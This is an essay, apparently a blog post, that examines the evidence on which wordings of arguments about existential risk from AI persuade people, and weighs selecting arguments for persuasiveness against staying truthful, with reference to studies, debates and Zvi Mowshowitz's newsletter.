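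Messages that change people's opinions may not be the ones that get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, by more than ten percentage points. Across versions of the conversation, the effect on opinions was uncorrelated with the effect on signatures. Conversations full of information were relatively good at changing opinions but had no such advantage in getting people to sign. If the same is true of AI risk, researchers can't identify the wording that gets people to act by measuring only belief.

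### Testing arguments one at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to testing the kind of material Mowshowitz collects. The research group gave each participant either one of ten arguments for AI risk or a control text, introduced in the same way, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction or disempowerment before and after reading.

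The real arguments raised the estimate by about 1.3% on average. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. People rated the music argument more compelling than eight of the ten real ones, though it was among the worst at raising estimates. One participant scored an argument four out of five and cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Ratings of how compelling an argument is seem nearly useless for predicting whether it changes anyone's mind.

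In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. A message that persuades people when tested alone may therefore be less persuasive on the internet, where somebody will supply the counterarguments.

The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested that it reassured many participants, because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants began with an average estimate of 24%.

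### Older studies and the Munk debate

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory texts on AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers, and gave low ratings to texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that people already worried about AI tend to admire. But the ratings measured how much the researchers liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, so a text could score well without persuading them that AI is risky. One reader pointed out that an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won. The winner, a four-post series by Jacob Steinhardt, hardly discusses the risk until its last post.

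In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, studied news articles and videos for *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Every participant saw a media item and answered the same questions before and after, and there was no control group. One measure was whether people named AI when asked what might cause human extinction, but someone who has just watched Elon Musk warn about AI is quite likely to think of it. The organisation also asked separate samples of Americans a similar open question. It counted 24% as aware of the risk in an earlier survey and 34% in a later one, but such surveys don't show which message, if any, caused the increase.

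On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, arguing for the motion that AI is an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records that support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell. The final figure was first announced as 61%. Von Wendt (2023) explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and that it is unknown how many people replied. That swing could be due entirely to differences in who replied.

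A working voting system wouldn't have helped much. The audience was already following the subject, and there was no comparison group that heard something else. Munk Debates also passed on a report that only 3% of people had changed their opinions, but this is the net change. It would be the same if 20% had switched one way and 17% the other. Because the swing decides the winner, people can also help their side win by voting for the other side at the start.

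### How this bears on Mowshowitz's preferences

Mowshowitz preferred "extinction risk" to "existential risk", but none of these studies compares the two. Several surveys have used the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which contains the word "extinction". Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement among the public, while Kestin and Soares cite 70% among American voters, about 40% among Harvard undergraduates, and 93% among their own audience before the talk began. Because agreement with the same sentence varies so much between groups, these figures can't isolate the effect of one word. That would require changing the word for a random half of one sample, which would be cheap.

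The AI Impacts poll gives a little support to Mowshowitz's liking for Andrew Critch's argument from speed, since a speed argument was among the best at raising estimates. But with 500 people and 11 texts, only about 45 people would have read each one, so the argument's high rank among the ten may be due to chance. Christopher Nolan's remark that AI researchers speak of their "Oppenheimer moment" is partly an appeal to experts, and such appeals did badly in the same poll and with conservatives in the focus groups.

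Mowshowitz thought media projects were "certainly" a good idea. Headlines can shift beliefs for at least a few minutes, but nobody in these studies watched a full documentary. Trippenbach and colleagues mention research from the 1940s onwards which found that voters were influenced mainly by people they knew. This gives some reason to send a letter to family, as Rob Bensinger did, but doesn't show what the letter should say. There is no evidence on whether Boromir, the sales-call joke or the observation about pessimistic optimists persuades people.

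It would also be useful to know whether a well-informed person can predict what will persuade everyone else. The machine-learning researchers' ratings suggest not, but AI Impacts found that the arguments its staff considered worst also did roughly worst with the public. Mowshowitz could check his own predictions by writing down which wordings he expects to persuade best before somebody tests them.

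## Should arguments be refined in order to persuade?

Once somebody can measure which wording persuades, they can keep rewriting until they find one that does. Mowshowitz does something looser. Many people post arguments, he picks out some of them, and his readers can reuse the ones they like. The case for doing this deliberately has three premises:

- Most people have a poor understanding of the argument for existential risk from AI.
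- Those who reject it do so for different reasons.
- A new wording can get the same content across to someone the old wording missed.

If these are true, people who believe the argument should try many wordings and keep the ones that work.

### Testing the premises

Even professional reviewers misunderstand the argument. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, the *New York Times* reviewer complained that the book never defines superintelligence. Steven Adler, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies* (2025), pointed out that the definition is on page 4. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that existing AI systems have shown no malice. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Mowshowitz answers that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent rather than malicious, as people are when they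 destroy something because it is in their way.

Still, some people understand the argument and reject it, and believers are tempted to treat every rejection as a misreading. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its case depended on a sudden jump in AI capability. Mowshowitz said this felt like arguing with a phantom, but Collier stood by her reading. One of his readers reasonably asked him what the argument relies on at a minimum. Constant rewording makes that question harder to answer, because each version relies on slightly different assumptions, and believers may tell a critic who refutes one assumption that the argument never depended on it.

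The second premise has better support. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #21* that people have "wildly different reasons" for rejecting or believing in the danger. The same issue contains several examples. The economist Bryan Caplan thought that anyone who really expected doom should borrow heavily, since they might never have to repay. An essay in the magazine *Noema* dismissed the danger of a rogue AI because of physical limits. An advocate of faster AI who posts as Based Beff Jezos seemed, according to Dan Hendrycks, to be fine with AI replacing humans. Each would need a different answer, and a clearer account of the risk wouldn't help with Jezos, whose disagreement is about values.

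Mowshowitz gives Garry Tan as an example of why it helps to know a person's reasons. Tan had called e/acc, the movement to accelerate AI, an inspirational ideology. He didn't say what his view depended on until someone asked him what he found inspirational in it, since most of its posts seemed to dismiss existential risk. He then said it depended on whether superintelligence will have "inherent intent".

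Mowshowitz's reply, that some people would give an openly released system goals anyway, is a good one, but it is a new argument rather than a rewording of the old one. It replaces the premise that AI will develop goals by itself, which Tan can go on doubting, with a premise about what people will do. The new argument is also open to a different objection. Tan wanted more good people to have better AI, so he could accept that bad people will give their systems bad goals and say that good people's systems will stop them. Mowshowitz and Tan would then have to discuss whether defence can keep up with attack. The instalment records no answer from Tan.

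So the third premise is true less often than it seems. People who change an argument to suit a listener often end up making a different claim, which somebody then has to check as well.

### Persuasion and truth

A process that keeps whatever persuades people can convince them of a false claim as easily as a true one. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes between asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right, and symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least under good conditions, because the side that is right can produce better evidence. Violence, rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric. For example, health officials can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and tobacco companies can make one about a man with cancer from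 asbestos who was saved by research they funded.

Alexander writes that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence". He doesn't want anyone to give up these weapons, since opponents will use theirs, but he warns against mistaking them for a long-term solution.

Selecting wordings for persuasiveness can favour misleading ones, because they can leave out awkward qualifications. Suppose campaigners test 50 sound wordings and 50 misleading ones for persuasiveness, and 20% of the sound wordings pass, against 40% of the misleading ones. The campaigners keep ten sound wordings and 20 misleading ones, so the misleading share rises from half to two-thirds.

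Refining an argument to persuade can also lead to understatement. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* includes examples of AI systems behaving in alien ways, and a commentator called Janus said that much stranger ones exist. Mowshowitz agreed, but explained that readers had to be able to believe the examples.

The Center for AI Safety faced the wider objection in 2022, when it offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments. Entrants to the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* were asked for paragraphs, or one-liners of at most 25 words, aimed at policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers. The judges would consider both effectiveness and soundness, and entries "must not be misleading".

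One entrant submitted two versions of the same paragraph. In the first, the entrant argues that we already have superhuman intelligences called corporations, that we tell them to do what shareholders want and don't much like the results, and that AI would be like this but a thousand times faster. The second replaces corporations with governments and shareholders with voters. A speaker could use the first with left-wing audiences and the second with right-wing ones. Both comparisons may be fair, but a speaker who chooses between them to suit the audience isn't choosing based on accuracy.

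The best-known complaint in the comments was that the organisers were paying for arguments "explicitly optimized to be convincing (rather than true)", on one side only, and were even asking for one-liners. The reader who made it conceded that the competition might be worth running anyway. The organisers replied that they wanted arguments that were both sound and effective. Someone suggested giving half the money to arguments against AI risk, and someone else objected that this would pay for the other side's rhetoric. Another proposal was to reward refutations of the entries. LessWrong's moderators took the announcement off the front page, which is for posts that explain rather than persuade.

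The most useful suggestion was to test whether people understood an explanation by quizzing them on how someone worried about AI would answer various questions. They could pass without agreeing with any of the answers. Unlike selecting arguments for agreement, refining them for understanding gives some advantage to the truth, because a clearer version of a bad argument makes its flaws easier to see.

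The results appear in the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022). There were over 800 entries, many taken from existing work. Twenty-nine volunteers selected entries, staff checked the facts, and the organisation published roughly the top tenth. When a reader asked for a ranking, the organisers said they didn't have enough data to rank the 80 or so winners accurately. So they had chosen what their volunteers and staff thought was good. This avoided the worst of the drift but lost much of the benefit, since insiders may not know what persuades other people.

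Even a sound argument can persuade people of the wrong thing. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* blames the people who warned about superintelligence for inspiring the creation of OpenAI and other AI companies by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. Matthew Yglesias, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that most leading AI companies are run by people who once shared the worry, though he blames personal rivalry and commercial pressure for the change. A listener can accept that AI will be powerful but reject the warning about losing control of it, and a one-liner about its power makes this easier.

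### Does Mowshowitz limit the drift?

Public criticism of weak arguments on one's own side can remove some of the misleading ones, but occasional criticism isn't enough. Suppose critics catch 15 of the 20 misleading wordings that passed the test, and wrongly throw out one of the ten sound ones. That leaves five misleading wordings and nine sound ones, so 36% are misleading. If the critics catch only half of the misleading wordings, ten are left with the nine sound ones, which is slightly worse than the mixture the campaigners started with.

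Across the 17 items in the instalments from *AI #21* and *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz faults two arguments from his own side: David Krueger's account of creeping automation and Rob Bensinger's conditions for having AI solve alignment. But he lets Andrew Critch's weak statistic on extinct species pass without comment.

Mowshowitz is also kinder to allies. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident and would like to insert "probably" into the title of their book, but he calls this one of several "reasonable mistakes in context". He calls the usual arguments that superintelligence will turn out fine "Obvious Nonsense". He may be right about both, but a critic who makes allowances for one side will miss more of that side's errors. His criticism probably removes some bad arguments, but far fewer than three-quarters of them.

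### Plain speaking and the California bill

People who agree about the danger still disagree about how openly to describe it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that they should name what they think is the real problem, politely but without embarrassment, because listeners pick up on a speaker's shame. He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years.

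Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought it had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been weaker still.

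Soares thought the message had been too timid. Senator Ted Cruz had said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance had said it would protect existing technology companies, but neither was talking about a threat to human life. Soares added that it looks "fishy" to believe everyone might die and then ask for annual reports.

He concedes that the episode fits both views. It seems to support his own even less than he allows, because Cruz and Vance are national politicians who had no say over a California bill. Their remarks show what they thought of AI regulation but don't explain why this bill failed.

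Soares also cites the early response to his book as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised it in private. This is encouraging, but a campaign for new laws needs politicians to speak in public. The friend was surprised by the endorsements but pointed out that a blunt message that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

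A blogger called Nomads Vagabonds accepts the book's account of the danger but rejects its demands. The blogger argues that anyone who expects an apocalypse should propose only what politicians will seriously consider, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replies that whether this is right depends on how much the modest measures would achieve. If a halt to AI development would cut the risk by 50 percentage points but has a 2% chance of adoption, its expected reduction in risk is one point. For a modest law with a 40% chance of adoption, the expected reduction is two points if the law would cut the risk by five points, but only 0.2 if it would cut the risk by half a point.

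Yudkowsky and Soares think modest laws would achieve very little, so it makes sense for them to ask for the halt. Mowshowitz expects more from such laws and advises people who agree with him to argue for the laws while saying they would also support the halt. The philosopher William MacAskill puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that promoting the book's view could do harm if it draws people away from better strategies.

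Plain speaking also requires different words from people with different views. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of survival at around 0.5–2%, so the title of their book roughly matches their view. Arnold (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, is less confident than they are but defends their right to use it. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and repeats the title because it is catchy is exaggerating, and searching for the most persuasive wording encourages such exaggeration.

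### Anger built on false claims

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, and some of those reasons are false. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz discusses a report from Washington by the writer Jasmine Sun, who found a varied populist coalition against AI. He thinks many of its concerns are unfounded. He gives the example of a video with 72,000 likes about a couple whose groundwater had dried up. The cause was construction debris from a data centre that hadn't been switched on and didn't use local groundwater, but a post sharing the video presented the damage as what AI does to people's homes.

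Andy Masley, who worries about AI risk and leads the effective altruism community in Washington, wrote what Sun's report calls the industry's best rebuttal of such claims about water. Mowshowitz finds it galling that people worried about existential risk are defending the industry from unfair attacks, while people he calls "ruthless liars" have convinced many lawmakers that the risk is a marketing stunt. He asks when the worried people may stop "advocating for the locally correct answer", and replies, "I'm very much not there."

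In the British trial of messages about AI, environmental harm did far better than extinction at making people willing to act, and joining an angry coalition could bring campaigners against extinction voters they lack. But Alexander's advice to use symmetric weapons does not justify false claims, which are worse than symmetric weapons because they help the other side as soon as somebody checks them. False claims do particular harm to people who warn about superintelligence, who are asking for trust about something that nobody can observe yet.

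Mowshowitz's question also combines several choices. A person can oppose a data centre alongside neighbours angry about their power bills, or leave a false claim about groundwater in a video uncorrected, without saying anything false. Repeating that claim would mean saying something false. Campaigners can get much of the benefit of an alliance from the complaints that are true.

### An argument or a worldview?

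In the Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel (2025) compares the debate over AI risk to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She found many of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments "alarmingly compelling". Then she read people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and found them compelling too. Although she is trained in philosophy and can usually compare two arguments, she struggled to take both sides seriously at the same time.

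Samuel concluded that each side has a worldview made up of assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. The parts support one another, so a faulty one can be hard to notice. The essay's charge of selling something applies to both sides, although her headline names only one. *The philosophy to shrimp pipeline*, a Vox newsletter, gives the essay a milder title and says she thinks the best view may be neither of the two.

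The best replies come from people writing about the book. Kelsey Piper writes in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (The Argument) that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. Mowshowitz restates the book's case in three steps: superintelligence might come soon; if developers build it with anything like current techniques, it will pursue some goal in ways that humans are unlikely to survive; and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, it will be too late to fix. The conclusion is that nobody should build it for now.

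This is an argument, and it partly answers the complaint by Barnett and colleagues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state their premises clearly. Most of the disagreement is about the second step and whether the behaviour of today's AI systems can settle it. Samuel is right that the two sides read the same evidence differently. A better analogy is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't accept analogies as evidence, and that person needs an argument about what should count as evidence.

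### Mowshowitz's own manner

In her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, Collier makes a criticism that applies directly to Rhetorical Innovation. She notes that Mowshowitz and Alexander recommend the book to general readers even though they disagree with parts of it and are much less certain of its main premise. She understands the temptation to welcome anything that draws attention to AI risk, but answers that "Details matter". Mowshowitz does publish his disagreements, but people who buy the book on his recommendation, or who hear an argument passed on by one of his readers, may never see them.

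John Pressman, another reviewer of the book, had a more personal dispute with Mowshowitz, who wrote that Pressman had deliberately presented his case in "a hostile and esoteric manner". Pressman replied under the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's post that he didn't understand the complaint and considered his review basically fair. A third person, who had to reread part of the review to follow it, guessed that Mowshowitz had misunderstood it too.

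His tone can also make his arguments less persuasive. His entire answer to MacAskill's complaint about the book's fiction and parables is "Okie dokie." A reader who shares the complaint learns only that Mowshowitz doesn't. In *AI #21*, he tells researchers in AI ethics that the absence of their leaders' signatures from the extinction statement is "100% entirely on you". He then asks what version they would have signed, and offers to add a clause about not ignoring more immediate dangers. Asking the people a message failed to reach is a good way to refine it, but they would probably be more willing to answer if he hadn't blamed them first.

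The newsletter's length makes the arguments harder for outsiders to find. Rhetorical Innovation was the seventeenth of 22 entries in the table of contents of *AI #21*. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by someone who hadn't thought much about AI risk and who mentions reading Mowshowitz only "before he switched his blog to covering AI". Alexander's review led this reader to the book.
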